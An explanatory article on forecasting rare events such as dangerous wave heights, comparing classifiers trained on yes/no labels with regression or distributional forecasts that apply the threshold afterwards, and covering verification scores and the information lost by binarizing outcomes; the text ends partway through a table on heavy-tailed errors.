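# Forecasting Rare Events by Thresholding a Regression or by Direct Classification

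## Two ways to forecast a rare event

A rare event is often defined as a number crossing a limit, called the event threshold. A gale is a wind above a certain speed, a bad debt is an account overdrawn by more than a certain sum, and the operator of a language model might count a day as an incident if the share of harmful outputs exceeds some limit. When such crossings are rare, typically occurring in a few per cent of cases or fewer, each one is called a spike. Spikes can be forecast in two ways. Direct classification trains a model on yes/no labels that record whether the outcome crossed the event threshold. Indirect classification forecasts the outcome itself, as a single number or as a probability distribution, and derives the yes or no from that forecast. Weather forecasters have long used both, and their comparisons of the two have not all agreed.

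For example, Cerqueira and Torgo (2022), in *Exceedance Probability Forecasting via Regression*, tried to forecast very high waves using hourly records from 2000 to 2020 from a buoy in the open sea 13 kilometres from Halifax, Canada. Such waves endanger ships and can wreck wave-energy machines, which operators should shut down in time. Cerqueira and Torgo used significant wave height, a standard measure of how rough the sea is. They set the event threshold at the 99th percentile of heights in the training data, which averaged 3.17 metres, and tried to predict from 1 to 24 hours ahead whether the sea would exceed it. Their 49 predictors were the day of the year and the last six hourly values of eight variables, including wave height, wind speed, gusts and sea temperature. They excluded cases in which the waves had already exceeded the threshold during those six hours, because a forecast is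 useful only before the event begins.

For a forecast six hours ahead, both routes turn each past hour into one row of training data, made up of the 49 numbers and a label. On the direct route, the label is 1 if the waves exceeded 3.17 metres six hours later and 0 if they did not. A classifier such as logistic regression learns from these rows and, given the latest 49 numbers, returns a probability of a spike. On the indirect route, the label is the measured wave height in metres six hours later. A regression model learns to predict this height, and the event threshold is applied only afterwards.

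Replacing the height with a label is called binarization, and it discards information. A sea of 3.1 metres gets the same label, 0, as a flat calm, and a sea of 3.2 metres gets the same label, 1, as one of 8 metres. Much of the debate over the two approaches is about whether this loss matters.

Some notation will save words. Let Y be the outcome (the wave height six hours from now), X the predictors (everything known now) and c the event threshold. The quantity that both routes try to estimate is

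P(Y > c | X),

the probability that the outcome exceeds the threshold, given the predictors. The base rate is P(Y > c), the share of all occasions on which the event happens. Over the whole record at Halifax it is about 1%, because Cerqueira and Torgo chose c to make it so. A base rate that low brings class imbalance with it: the training data contain about a hundred times as many 0s as 1s.

### Three versions of the indirect route

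The simplest way to use a point forecast, a single predicted number, is to compare it with the event threshold and warn if the predicted wave height is above 3.17 metres. This gives a yes or no but no probability. Suppose the model predicts 2.9 metres and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. There is no warning, even though the waves have a 25% chance of exceeding 3.17 metres. With symmetrical errors, a point forecast reaches the threshold only when the chance of the event reaches 50%, which may hardly ever happen for rare events.

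The calculation above is an example of the next version, which adds an assumed error distribution to the point forecast and computes the probability of a spike from it. Cerqueira and Torgo proposed this method using the Weibull distribution, a skewed curve that earlier work had fitted to wave heights. They estimated its shape and scale from the training data and set its location equal to the point forecast. The probability of a spike is then 1 − F(c), where F is the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of a value no greater than c. The method takes little extra work because any forecasting model can supply the point forecast. But its probabilities are rough, and nothing ensures that spikes occur on 20% of the occasions when it forecasts a 20% probability. The shape and scale come from the wave heights in general, not from the forecasting model's errors, and they are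 the same on every occasion. Also, the location in the usual form of the Weibull is the lowest possible value, not the middle, so a point forecast of 3.2 metres would make a spike certain.

A full distributional forecast lets the whole distribution depend on the predictors. Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, did this for strong winds and heavy hourly rain at weather stations in southeastern France, one to six hours ahead. They chose a family of distributions beforehand and trained a neural network to output its parameters for each occasion. Training adjusts the parameters to make the observed wind speeds or rainfalls more likely, using every observation, however far it is from the event threshold c. The probability of a spike is the area of the predicted distribution above c. For comparison, they built a direct classifier with the same predictors and network,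 changing only the output and the training objective.

Forecasting the spread as well as the mean helps distinguish two days with the same expected wave height, say 2.5 metres. The standard deviation might be 0.2 metres on a settled day and 0.8 metres on a day with a storm nearby. Under a bell curve, the chance of exceeding 3.17 metres is then about 0.04% on the settled day and 20% on the other. A point forecast is the same for both days, and combining it with a fixed error distribution gives both the same chance of exceeding the threshold. If the spread is constant, forecasting it for each day adds nothing. Baggio and Muzy's theoretical analysis assumes a bell curve with a known, constant spread, so their model has to learn only the mean.

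There are other ways to estimate a distribution. Quantile regression forests, which average many decision trees, do so without assuming a particular family of distributions. Methods from extreme value theory model only the part above some high level. Weather services run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and use the share of its members above c as the probability. With any of these methods, one fitted model works for any threshold, while a classifier works directly only for the threshold it was trained on. If the harbour master at Halifax needs forecasts for 2.8 metres instead of 3.17, someone must train a new classifier.

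### The event threshold and the alarm cut-off

A probability is not yet a warning. Somebody has to decide how high it must be before the alarm goes off, and that level is the alarm cut-off, here written p*. The event threshold c belongs to the outcome and carries its units, metres in the case of waves; it settles what counts as a spike. The alarm cut-off belongs to the forecast and is a probability. At Halifax one could leave c at 3.17 metres and set p* at 10%. With the bell-curve errors assumed above, that means an alarm whenever the point forecast exceeds about 2.66 metres. The line for the point forecast has moved down half a metre, and the definition of a spike is what it was. (How low to set p* depends mainly on what a miss costs compared with a false alarm.)

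People easily confuse the two because the literature uses the word "threshold" for both. Hong, Ghosh and Srinivasan (2016) wanted to predict which parts from a factory would fail their quality tests. The thresholding in their title, *Dealing with Class Imbalance using Thresholding*, is the choice of an alarm cut-off, as the quality tests had already determined which parts were bad.

### Scoring the warnings

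Take 1,000 days with 10 spikes. A forecaster raises 30 alarms, and 7 of them are correct.

| | Spike | No spike | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 7 | 23 | 30 |
| No alarm | 3 | 967 | 970 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The 3 spikes without an alarm are misses, and the 23 alarms without a spike are false alarms. The hit rate is the share of spikes that had an alarm, 7 out of 10 or 70%. Precision is the share of alarms followed by a spike, 7 out of 30 or 23%. The false-alarm rate is the share of quiet days that had an alarm (23 out of 990, or 2.3%), not the share of alarms that were false (23 out of 30, or 77%). Accuracy is the share of all days on which the forecast was right, 974 out of 1,000 or 97.4%. A forecaster who never raises an alarm has a higher accuracy, 99%, because 990 of the 1,000 days are quiet.

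These measures have different names in different fields. The hit rate is also called the probability of detection or recall, and precision is also called the frequency of hits. Ebert and Milne (2022) point out in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* that some writers use "hit rate" to mean accuracy, so a reported hit rate of 97% may not show that the forecasts detected any events.

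Ebert and Milne take their main example from 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published his tornado forecasts for that spring. Of his 2,803 predictions, 100 were for a tornado, and 28 of those came true. In all, 51 tornadoes occurred. His accuracy was over 96%, but critics noticed at once that he would have reached 98.2% by predicting no tornado every time. Finley still had skill, because if he had placed his 100 tornado predictions at random, he could have expected fewer than two to come true.

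The philosopher Charles Peirce published a better measure the same year. The Peirce skill score is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which for the 1,000 days is 0.70 − 0.023, or about 0.68. A perfect forecaster scores 1, while a forecaster who always or never raises an alarm scores 0, as does one who tosses a coin, on average. Ebert and Milne show that the score also equals the number of correct forecasts due to skill divided by the number a perfect forecaster would get through skill. Thirty alarms scattered at random over the 1,000 days would give 960.6 correct days on average. The forecaster had 974, so skill accounts for 13.4. A perfect forecaster raises only 10 alarms, which would give 980.2 correct days on average if placed at random, and gets all 1,000 days right, so skill accounts for 19.8. Dividing 13.4 by 19.8 again gives about 0.68.

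### Scoring the probabilities

The scores so far can be calculated from the alarms alone, but the remaining ones require probabilities. Suppose the forecaster had stated a 23.3% chance of a spike on each of the 30 alarm days and a 0.31% chance on each of the other 970.

These forecasts are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies (7 in 30 is 23.3%, and 3 in 970 is 0.31%). With an alarm cut-off of 50%, the same forecaster would never raise an alarm, even though the probabilities are right. Calibration alone is also not enough to make a forecast useful, since someone who says 1% every day is calibrated but gives no indication of which days are riskier.

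The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for a spike and 0 for none, so lower is better. The forecaster scores 0.0084, and a person who always says 1% scores 0.0099, which is the base rate times one minus the base rate. Both scores are tiny because spikes are rare, so forecasters usually report the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the score for always stating the base rate. Here it is 0.16. A perfect forecast gets 1, always stating the base rate gets 0, and a worse forecast than that gets a negative number.

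The logarithmic score is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is again better, and zero is perfect. Unlike the Brier score, it clearly separates very low forecasts when a spike occurs. A forecast of 1% that day gets a logarithmic score of 4.6, and a forecast of 0.1% gets 6.9. Their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998, which are almost the same. Direct classifiers are usually trained to minimise the logarithmic score, which is then called binary cross-entropy. Both scores are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability.

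The AUC (area under the ROC curve) measures how well the forecasts rank spike days above quiet days. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every alarm cut-off, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen spike day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen quiet day, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no ability to tell the days apart, and 1 means a perfect ranking. The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it does not measure calibration. For a fixed event threshold, the probability from the Halifax Weibull method rises with the point forecast, so it ranks the days in practically the same order as predicted wave height alone. A high AUC is therefore evidence for the forecasting model but hardly any evidence for the distribution that Cerqueira and Torgo attached to it.

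| Score | The forecaster | No alarms, 1% every day |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 0% |
| Precision | 23% | undefined |
| Accuracy | 97.4% | 99.0% |
| Peirce skill score | 0.68 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.0084 | 0.0099 |
| Brier skill score | 0.16 | 0 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.037 | 0.056 |
| AUC | 0.84 | 0.5 |

The same forecasts have a skill of 0.68 on the Peirce score and 0.16 on the Brier score. The Peirce score divides the 23 false alarms by 990 quiet days, so they barely lower it. The Brier score depends on how close the probabilities are to certainty, and even on an alarm day the forecast probability of a spike is low.

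### Where the terms come from

The phrase "indirect classification" comes from statisticians around David Hand in the late 1990s. *Supervised Classification Problems* (Kelly, Hand and Adams, 1999) cites a 1998 simulation study of "indirect prognostic classification". Later users cite *Supervised classification with structured class definitions* (Hand, Li and Adams, 2001). The manual for ipred, a package for the statistical language R, credits the framework to that paper.

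Classifying bank accounts as good or bad was an early application. Banks had usually trained classifiers on those two labels, but "bad" is defined by quantities such as the amount overdrawn on a given date. *Direct versus indirect credit scoring classifications* (2002) therefore describes the alternative of predicting those quantities first, for example by regression, and then applying the definition to the predictions. This is the thresholded point forecast, which gives no probability.

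The general framework allows several quantities and a more complicated rule. It divides the data into explanatory variables (the X above), intermediate variables that define the class, and the class itself. A spike is the special case with one intermediate variable and one line. The worked example in the ipred manual is glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. A small decision tree with fixed cut-points gives the diagnosis from three measurements, one of nerve-fibre loss and two of the patient's field of vision. Doctors want to catch the disease early, and nerve damage comes before any measurable loss of vision. So the indirect classifier predicts the three measurements from a laser scan of the nerve and the patient's history, then applies the tree to the predictions. The package's documentation page, *Indirect Classification*, has another example, in which a case belongs to the class only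 if three measurements all exceed their limits.

Forecasters can often choose how to define the event. Kelly and colleagues noted that many similar definitions of a class may be equally acceptable, and proposed adopting whichever can be predicted most accurately. The 99th percentile used at Halifax was also a chosen convention. Cerqueira and Torgo preferred it to an expert's judgement because it can be applied to other data.

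Other authors use "direct" and "indirect" differently. Hong and colleagues describe two approaches to class imbalance. Their direct approach moves the alarm cut-off, and their indirect approach rebalances the training data by giving the rare class more weight or sampling it more often. Both are direct classification in the credit-scoring sense, since the model learns from labels either way. Cerqueira and Torgo use "Direct" for counting the ensemble members whose forecasts are above the event threshold, which is indirect in the credit-scoring sense because each member forecasts a wave height. They also use "direct method" for training a separate model for each number of hours ahead. Brown (2000), in *Direct Classification with Indirect Data*, sorts inputs by the value of an unknown function without first estimating the function. This is close to direct classification, but his examples are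 the function's numerical values rather than yes/no labels.

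## The case for forecasting the quantity and applying the threshold afterwards

Near-misses are more common than the rare events themselves. If the outcome follows a bell curve and 1% of occasions exceed the event threshold, another 2.4% fall short of it by less than half a standard deviation. If only 0.1% exceed it, near-misses outnumber events almost four to one. A regression model can learn nearly as much about dangerous seas from a storm that raised the waves at Halifax to 3.1 metres as from one that raised them to 3.2.

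A regression can also learn about rare events from ordinary hours. Suppose that each extra metre per second of wind adds ten centimetres to the waves, in light winds and gales alike. A model can estimate that figure from thousands of quiet hours and apply it when a gale arrives. In the first version of *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026), Baggio and Muzy explained the advantage of distributional forecasts in this way, saying that the model can learn from "moderate and mild intensity events". This assumes that whatever moves the outcome on ordinary days also moves it on extreme ones. If gales behave differently, the quiet hours are little help. Where the assumption holds, one can calculate how much information is lost by training on labels that record only whether the threshold was crossed.

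### What a label is worth

In the simplest case, there are no predictors, and the outcome Y is normally distributed with known standard deviation σ and unknown mean μ. If Y is measured on N occasions, the natural estimate of μ is the average of the measured values, which has variance σ²/N.

With only the labels, one can count the spikes. Their share estimates the base rate p, with variance p(1 − p)/N. Getting from p back to μ requires knowing how fast p changes as the mean moves. Write z = (c − μ)/σ for the distance from the mean to the event threshold in standard deviations, and φ(z) for the height of the standard bell curve at that point. If the mean rises by a small amount d, the whole curve slides to the right and the base rate rises by φ(z)d/σ. An error of e in the share of spikes therefore becomes an error of σe/φ(z) in the mean, and the variance of the estimate is

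σ²p(1 − p) / (Nφ(z)²).

Dividing the variance from the measurements by the variance from the labels gives the share of the information about the mean that the labels keep:

φ(z)² / (p(1 − p)).

"Information" here means Fisher information, which in large samples is the reciprocal of the variance of the best estimate. A method that uses half the information therefore needs twice as many cases to reach the same precision.

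| Base rate | Information kept | Labels needed to match 1,000 measurements | Spikes among those labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 1,600 | 790 |
| 10% | 34% | 2,900 | 290 |
| 5% | 22% | 4,500 | 220 |
| 1% | 7% | 13,900 | 140 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 88,000 | 88 |

Labels lose more than a third of the information even when the threshold is at the mean, where they lose the least. At a base rate of 1%, it takes almost 14 years of labels to learn as much about the mean as from one year of measurements.

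Labels carry little information on average because few of them record a spike. At a base rate of 1%, a single spike is about as informative as seven measurements, because it is surprising and so shifts the estimate a long way. The other 99 labels in every hundred together provide less than a tenth of the information in one measurement.

The ratio is the same for the mean and for the probability of a spike, which is what a forecaster usually cares about. With 1,000 occasions and a true base rate of 1%, counting the spikes gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, nearly a third of the base rate. Estimating the mean from the measurements and calculating the area under the curve above c reduces the standard error to 0.08 points.

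### Dichotomized outcomes in medicine

Medical statisticians have argued about the same loss of information for decades, under the name of dichotomizing. A trial of a blood-pressure drug can record each patient's pressure, or only whether it fell below some target. Senn (2003) objected that the yes/no version means "trials are much bigger than they need be" and that it wastes resources and lives. He also rejected the common defence that a yes/no outcome is more relevant to patients. Blood pressure matters because high pressure leads to strokes, kidney damage and heart disease, and the measured pressure predicts those better than the yes/no result does. Senn argued that if a trial needs a clinically relevant outcome, it should use the strokes themselves rather than a threshold on blood pressure.

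That reply is weaker for some spikes. The 99th percentile at Halifax is a convention, like a blood-pressure target, but the height of a sea wall is a physical threshold. The sample-size argument applies in both cases, since it concerns how best to estimate the chance of a crossing, not whether the crossing matters. It is also stronger for spikes than for most trials. Recording only whether the threshold was crossed loses 36% of the information when about half the patients reach the target, and 93% when the event happens 1% of the time.

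Researchers have had a practical reason to dichotomize measurements, because logistic regression on yes/no data gives odds ratios, which doctors are used to reading. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, where the odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. Moser and Coombs (2004), in *Odds ratios for a continuous outcome variable without dichotomizing*, estimated the same odds ratios from a regression on the original measurements, so researchers no longer need to dichotomize to get them.

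This is easiest to see if the errors follow a logistic curve, which looks much like a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails. The log odds of exceeding the limit c are then (μ − c) divided by the scale of the curve. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points on average and the scale is 8 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14.5. The drug lowers the log odds by 5/8, which multiplies the odds of exceeding the limit by 0.54. Both the 5 and the 8 come from the measurements, without counting how many patients were above the limit. Because c cancels, the odds ratio is 0.54 for every limit, including one that hardly any patient exceeds.

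Statisticians call this property proportional odds. It restates the premise about gales and breezes, and it is often too strict. Faletto and Bien (2023), in *Predicting Rare Events by Shrinking Towards Proportional Odds*, relaxed it for rare events that follow a series of more common steps. In their example of online advertising, a user sees an advertisement, may click on it and may then buy something. Purchases are much rarer than clicks. The proportional odds model uses the same weights on the predictors for every step and changes only the intercept, so the clicks largely determine its predictions about purchases. Logistic regression on purchases alone does not use the information about who clicked. Faletto and Bien's method, PRESTO, gives each step its own weights but pulls them towards one another. It estimated the rare probabilities better than both other methods on simulated and real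 data.

A click without a purchase is a near-miss, so this supports the argument from near-misses even where there is no measured quantity or bell curve. It also counts against the strict version of the argument, because the proportional odds model was too inflexible.

A few extra labels can recover much of the information that a single label loses. Suppose again that the outcome follows a bell curve, and that we record which of three thresholds it exceeded, set so that 50%, 10% and 1% of outcomes exceed them. Together these labels keep 76% of the information about the mean, compared with 7% for the 1% threshold alone. Someone whose old records contain only "calm", "rough" and "dangerous" can therefore still get much of the benefit of forecasting the quantity and applying the threshold afterwards.

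### Adding predictors

So far the spike has had the same probability every day, and a forecaster needs to tell the days apart. Baggio and Muzy worked out what binarization costs in that case, using a model simple enough to solve:

Y = μ(X) + noise.

The predictable part μ(X) depends on the predictors and varies from day to day as a bell curve with standard deviation s. The noise is another bell curve, with standard deviation σ, that no one can predict. The probability of a spike on a given day is then

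P(Y > c | X) = Φ((μ(X) − c)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. How predictable the spikes are depends on the noise-to-signal ratio η² = σ²/s². If η² is 1, the predictors account for half the variance of the outcome, and if η² is 10 they account for a eleventh of it. The table gives the chance of a spike on three kinds of day when the base rate is 1%.

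| The day's mean μ(X) | η² = 1 | η² = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| Two standard deviations (2s) above average | 10% | 3.5% |
| Three standard deviations (3s) above average | 39% | 7% |

An event can therefore be rare overall and quite likely on a particular day. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) also draws this distinction. Having such days helps the indirect route a great deal. On the 39% day, the event threshold is only 0.3 standard deviations of noise above the mean, close to the middle of that day's distribution, where there are plenty of data for estimating the curve's shape. The forecaster has to estimate where the distribution has moved but needs to know almost nothing about its far tail. This is less true with η² = 10, because even on the best day in the table the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations away.

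Both methods estimate the spike probability for each day from N training cases. Baggio and Muzy measured each method's error as the squared difference between the estimated and true probabilities, averaged over days and possible training sets.

The indirect model estimates μ(X), and every measured value helps. The variance of its estimate is about σ²V₂/N, where V₂ is a constant that depends on the design of the network. An error in the mean then becomes an error in the probability through the height of the bell curve at the threshold, just as it did without predictors, so

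error of the indirect method ≈ (V₂/N) × the average of φ(z)²,

with z now the distance from that day's mean to the threshold in units of σ. On most days the threshold is far away and φ(z) is almost zero, so getting the mean slightly wrong makes practically no difference.

The classifier has only the labels, and a label is informative only if it could have gone either way. On a day when the chance of a spike is 0.05%, the label is almost certain to be 0 and the classifier learns next to nothing from it. The useful quantity is the variance of the label, P(1 − P), where P is that day's spike probability, and its average over all days is slightly less than p. In effect the classifier has about Np cases to learn from, where the indirect model has N. Its error comes out as

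error of the classifier ≈ (V₁/N) × A/(p − A),

where A is the average of P² and V₁ is the classifier's version of V₂.

As the event becomes rarer, the ratio of the two errors approaches a simple form:

error of the indirect method / error of the classifier ≈ K × p ln(1/p).

K depends on the noise and on the networks but not on p. The remaining factor, p ln(1/p), is 0.046 at a base rate of 1% and 0.0069 at 0.1%, so making the event ten times rarer improves the relative position of the indirect method by a factor of almost seven. The same factor appears in the formula for a single label. Far out in the tail, φ(z) is close to zp, so the share of information kept is close to z²p. Since z² grows roughly as 2 ln(1/p), that share is roughly proportional to p ln(1/p). Adding predictors changes the constant but not how the loss grows as the event becomes rarer.

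Both errors get smaller when there is a lot of noise, because when the predictors are nearly useless, the chance of a spike is close to 1% every day, which is easy to estimate. But a forecast that is nearly the same every day is of little use to anyone deciding when to worry, so skill scores fall as the noise increases, even though the estimated probabilities are closer to the truth.

Learning from limited data worsens the classifier's logarithmic score by about V₁/(2N) on average, whatever the base rate. The indirect model's penalty shrinks in proportion to p ln(1/p). A constant penalty matters more as events become rarer, because the score has less room to improve. Always forecasting the base rate scores 0.056 for a 1% event and 0.008 for a 0.1% event, so a penalty of 0.004 would be about 7% of the first score and half of the second.

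### The simulation and the falling Peirce score

Baggio and Muzy checked these formulas on artificial data, where the true probability is known for every case. Each case had 12 inputs drawn independently from normal distributions. The predictable part of the quantity was a weighted sum of the inputs' sines and cosines, with weights drawn at random once and then fixed. They trained two small neural networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 units. They trained one to minimize binary cross-entropy on the labels and the other to minimize the squared error of its predicted mean, which they then converted to a probability using the known σ.

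The experiment used 30 training sets of 65,536 cases each. Both networks were trained from scratch on each set and tested on the same 16,384 cases, to measure how much the forecasts varied with the training data. Base rates ranged from 30% down to 0.1%, at noise-to-signal ratios of 1 and 10. At the lowest base rate, a training set contains about 66 spikes, so the classifier has very few positive examples for setting its roughly 1,500 weights.

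The indirect network had the higher Peirce score at every base rate. The gap was small for common events and widened as they became rarer. The indirect network's score kept rising as the base rate fell, while the classifier's rose to a peak and then dropped.

The rise happens because, in this model, rarer spikes are easier to tell apart from ordinary days. A very high outcome usually needs help from both the predictable part and the noise. With η² = 1 they contribute equally on average, so on an occasion that just reaches the threshold, the predictable part is typically 0.9 standard deviations above normal for a 10% event, 1.6 for a 1% event and 2.2 for a 0.1% event. The conditions before a rare spike are therefore more unusual. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities, and raised an alarm whenever they exceeded the base rate, would have a Peirce score of about 0.59 for the 10% event,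 0.74 for the 1% event and 0.84 for the 0.1% event. (For calibrated forecasts, that alarm cut-off gives the highest Peirce score.)

The classifier benefits from unusual conditions in the same way, but it has fewer and fewer spikes to learn from. Its probabilities vary more from one training set to the next, relative to the base rate at which it has to raise an alarm, so days near the cut-off end up on the wrong side of it. According to the theory, with η² = 1, the resulting loss in the Peirce score is proportional to p to the power −0.83, so it grows nearly sevenfold each time the event becomes ten times rarer. For the indirect network, the loss is proportional to p to the power 0.17 and shrinks by about a third. The classifier's score rises at first because the clearer conditions outweigh the scarcity of labels, then falls past the peak as the scarcity becomes the larger effect.

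By contrast, the Brier skill score falls for both networks as events become rarer, because most forecasts stay far from certainty even when conditions are unusual. The classifier's score again falls faster.

The simulation supports the theory's prediction of how each method's error changes with the base rate. The theory does not supply V₁ and V₂, which depend on the networks, so Baggio and Muzy fitted one constant for each method at each noise level. The resulting curves matched the measured errors well, but only their shape is evidence for the theory, because their height was fitted. The theory also does not determine the base rate at which the indirect method's error becomes the lower of the two, since that depends on K. The finding that the indirect network had the lower error throughout comes from the simulation, with these networks and this amount of data.

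### What the proof assumes

An anonymous referee complained in *Review of manuscript egusphere-2026-3111* (2026) that the first version of Baggio and Muzy's paper made strong assumptions without mentioning them in the main text. In their reply, Baggio and Muzy agreed that the results hold only under the model's assumptions. The revised version states these assumptions and no longer assumes that errors in different parameters of a model are uncorrelated. The paper was still under review at *Natural Hazards and Earth System Sciences* in September 2026.

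The most important assumption is that the indirect model uses the correct family of distributions. In the simulation, the noise followed a bell curve and the conversion from mean to probability used one too. With the wrong family, more data bring the indirect forecast closer to a wrong answer. *Robust binary regression with continuous outcomes*, a paper in medical statistics, covers estimating the proportion of people above a cut-off from their measured values. It shows that maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting such a model, is sensitive to misspecification. The robust estimator it proposes is less sensitive, and is nearly as efficient as maximum likelihood when the assumed distribution is right.

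Assuming a known, constant spread also overstates the advantage of the indirect route. In the case without predictors, estimating σ from the same measurements multiplies the variance of the estimated spike probability by 1 + z²/2. The number of labels needed to match 1,000 measurements then falls from 13,900 to 3,800 at a base rate of 1%, and from 88,000 to 15,000 at 0.1%. The advantage is still large and still grows as the event becomes rarer. Baggio and Muzy's weather models had to estimate the spread, as the referee pointed out.

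The formulas also require large samples, which for the classifier means many spikes as well as many cases: Np, the expected number of spikes, must grow without limit. The theory therefore does not cover a record with five spikes, although people most want advice about records like this. The classifier would presumably do badly there, but the formulas cannot be used to estimate how badly.

The proof also leaves out bias, the error that remains after averaging predictions over many training sets. This was reasonable in the simulation, where the squared bias was five to ten times smaller than the variance. To get explicit formulas, Baggio and Muzy also treated V₁ and V₂ as the same on every kind of day, and in additional experiments they found only weak variation.

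Under these assumptions, both methods approach the same forecasts at any fixed threshold as the training data grow. The argument is therefore about how much data each method needs, and it is weaker when data are plentiful. An operator with ten million independent cases and a base rate of 5% has half a million spikes, and a classifier trained on that dataset may be as accurate as anyone needs.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to real outcomes, which are rarely bell-shaped. The referee thought the weather data differed too much from the model for the theory to predict anything about them. Baggio and Muzy replied that they were testing only whether the advantage of the distributional forecast grows as events become rarer, and in their wind and rain records it did. They originally claimed that extreme exceedances come mainly from shifts of the whole distribution and not from unpredictable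 outliers. In the revised version, they claim only that such shifts account for a substantial part of the signal that can be forecast, which leaves open how many spikes neither method could have forecast.

### One fit for every threshold

The indirect route has practical advantages that do not depend on the proof. Baggio and Muzy needed 17 classifiers to cover eight wind thresholds and nine rain thresholds, but only two distributional networks. Each model took less than two hours to train on a single graphics processor, so the extra training time was modest, but it would matter to a weather service with hundreds of users who each want their own threshold.

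Classifiers trained separately for each threshold can also contradict one another. One might give a 4% chance of waves above 3 metres while another gives a 5% chance of waves above 3.5 metres, though the second probability cannot be higher than the first. The risk is greatest at the rarest thresholds, where the classifiers' estimates are least stable. Probabilities calculated from a single forecast distribution cannot conflict in this way, because the probability of waves above 3 metres includes the probability of waves above 3.5 metres.

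The definition of an event can also change. If the harbour raises its limit after strengthening a wall, the old measurements remain as useful as before. Labels made with the old limit cannot be updated without those measurements, because they do not show which past spikes would still count.

The new limit might even be higher than any wave on record. Every label is then 0, and a classifier can learn only that the event does not happen. A fitted distribution still gives a probability, which may be the only number available to people deciding how high to build a harbour. But the record has no waves that high to check the probability against, so it depends on the tail shape someone chose for the distribution.

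## The case for training on the event itself

Whether waves at a harbour will exceed 3.17 metres is a yes/no question. A full distributional forecast answers it by estimating the chance of every possible wave height, most of which make no difference to the harbour. Supporters of direct classification consider this unnecessarily indirect. They also consider it risky, because the forecaster has to assume something about the shape of the distribution and may get it wrong.

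### Vapnik's principle

Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, gave the best-known statement of this view. In *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (2000), he advised people with limited data to "try to avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step".

Vapnik was arguing against an older way of classifying, which first estimates how the predictors are distributed in each class and then works out which class a new case probably belongs to. He pointed out that estimating a distribution is in general an ill-posed problem, meaning that small changes in the data can greatly change the estimate. In his example, each of two classes follows a bell curve in n dimensions. The older method then gives a quadratic rule with n(n + 3)/2 coefficients, which depend on accurate estimates of how every pair of predictors varies together. With the 49 predictors at Halifax, the quadratic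 rule would have 1,274 coefficients, while a linear rule, which needs only about n, would have about 49. Vapnik wrote that the quadratic rule seldom succeeds in high dimensions, and that people usually prefer the linear one even when they know the best rule is quadratic.

The distribution of wave heights is more general than the chance of exceeding 3.17 metres, because one can calculate the chance from the distribution but not the other way round. A point forecast estimates the average height, which is a separate quantity. Vapnik counted regression as a direct problem too, as long as one wants to know the regression function itself.

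Another argument for direct classification comes from the training objective. Nearly all hours at Halifax are fairly calm, so a regression model lowers its average error mainly by predicting calm seas well. A model too simple to fit both calm and rough seas will fit the calm ones. A classifier trained on the 3.17-metre label does not lower its training error by distinguishing half-metre seas from one-metre seas. *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which errors at extreme values of the predictors hardly affect ordinary training. Training only on the extremes is not an easy solution because it may leave too little data.

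However, both methods in Vapnik's example learn from the same predictors and class labels, so the intermediate step adds no information. At Halifax, the indirect route does add information, because it uses the measured heights. If the outcome follows a bell curve, labels for a 1% event lose 93% of the information about its mean. Vapnik offered his principle for problems with "a restricted amount of information", and replacing the heights with labels leaves even less. The principle therefore favours the classifier only if the indirect model's assumptions do more harm than the measurements do good.

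### What assumptions buy

Ng and Jordan studied a similar trade-off in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2001), which compares naive Bayes, a generative classifier, with logistic regression, a discriminative one. For the waves, naive Bayes would estimate how wind speed, temperature and the other predictors are distributed before spikes and before quiet hours, assuming that the predictors are independent within each class. It would then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of a spike from these distributions. Logistic regression fits the probability directly, without assuming independence.

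With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes. In the settings Ng and Jordan analysed, both methods produce linear rules. Logistic regression finds the best one, while naive Bayes may produce a worse one because its independence assumption is false. But naive Bayes can get close to its own limit with much less data. With n predictors, it needs a number of cases proportional to log n, provided that enough of the predictors carry information about the class, while logistic regression may need a number proportional to n. Doubling the number of predictors could therefore double the data logistic regression needs but add only a fixed amount for naive Bayes.

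Ng and Jordan tested this on 15 public datasets, averaging results over 1,000 random training-test splits of each. Naive Bayes usually did better when training data were scarce, and logistic regression tended to catch up or overtake it as the training set grew. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, noted that logistic regression did not end up ahead on six of the 15 datasets, mainly because those datasets were too small. They also tried a generative model with the more realistic assumption that predictors can be correlated. On the eight datasets with continuous predictors, this model beat logistic regression when there were few training cases and was about as good when there were many. They concluded that the choice depends on which model one has more confidence in.

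The assumed distribution of wave heights plays the same role as the independence assumption in naive Bayes. It lets the model learn from fewer cases, but if it is wrong, more data will not correct it. The comparison understates the case for thresholding a regression, though, because the regression learns from measured heights, which carry more information than event labels, while naive Bayes and logistic regression both learn from the same labels.

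### When the tail is heavier than assumed

Suppose a forecaster assumes that errors follow a bell curve, but they follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom. This distribution is also symmetrical and single-peaked, but large errors are much more common. The table compares the two with the same standard deviation.

| Distance above the mean | Bell curve | Student t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
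| 1 standard deviation | 15.9% | 9.1% | 0.6 |
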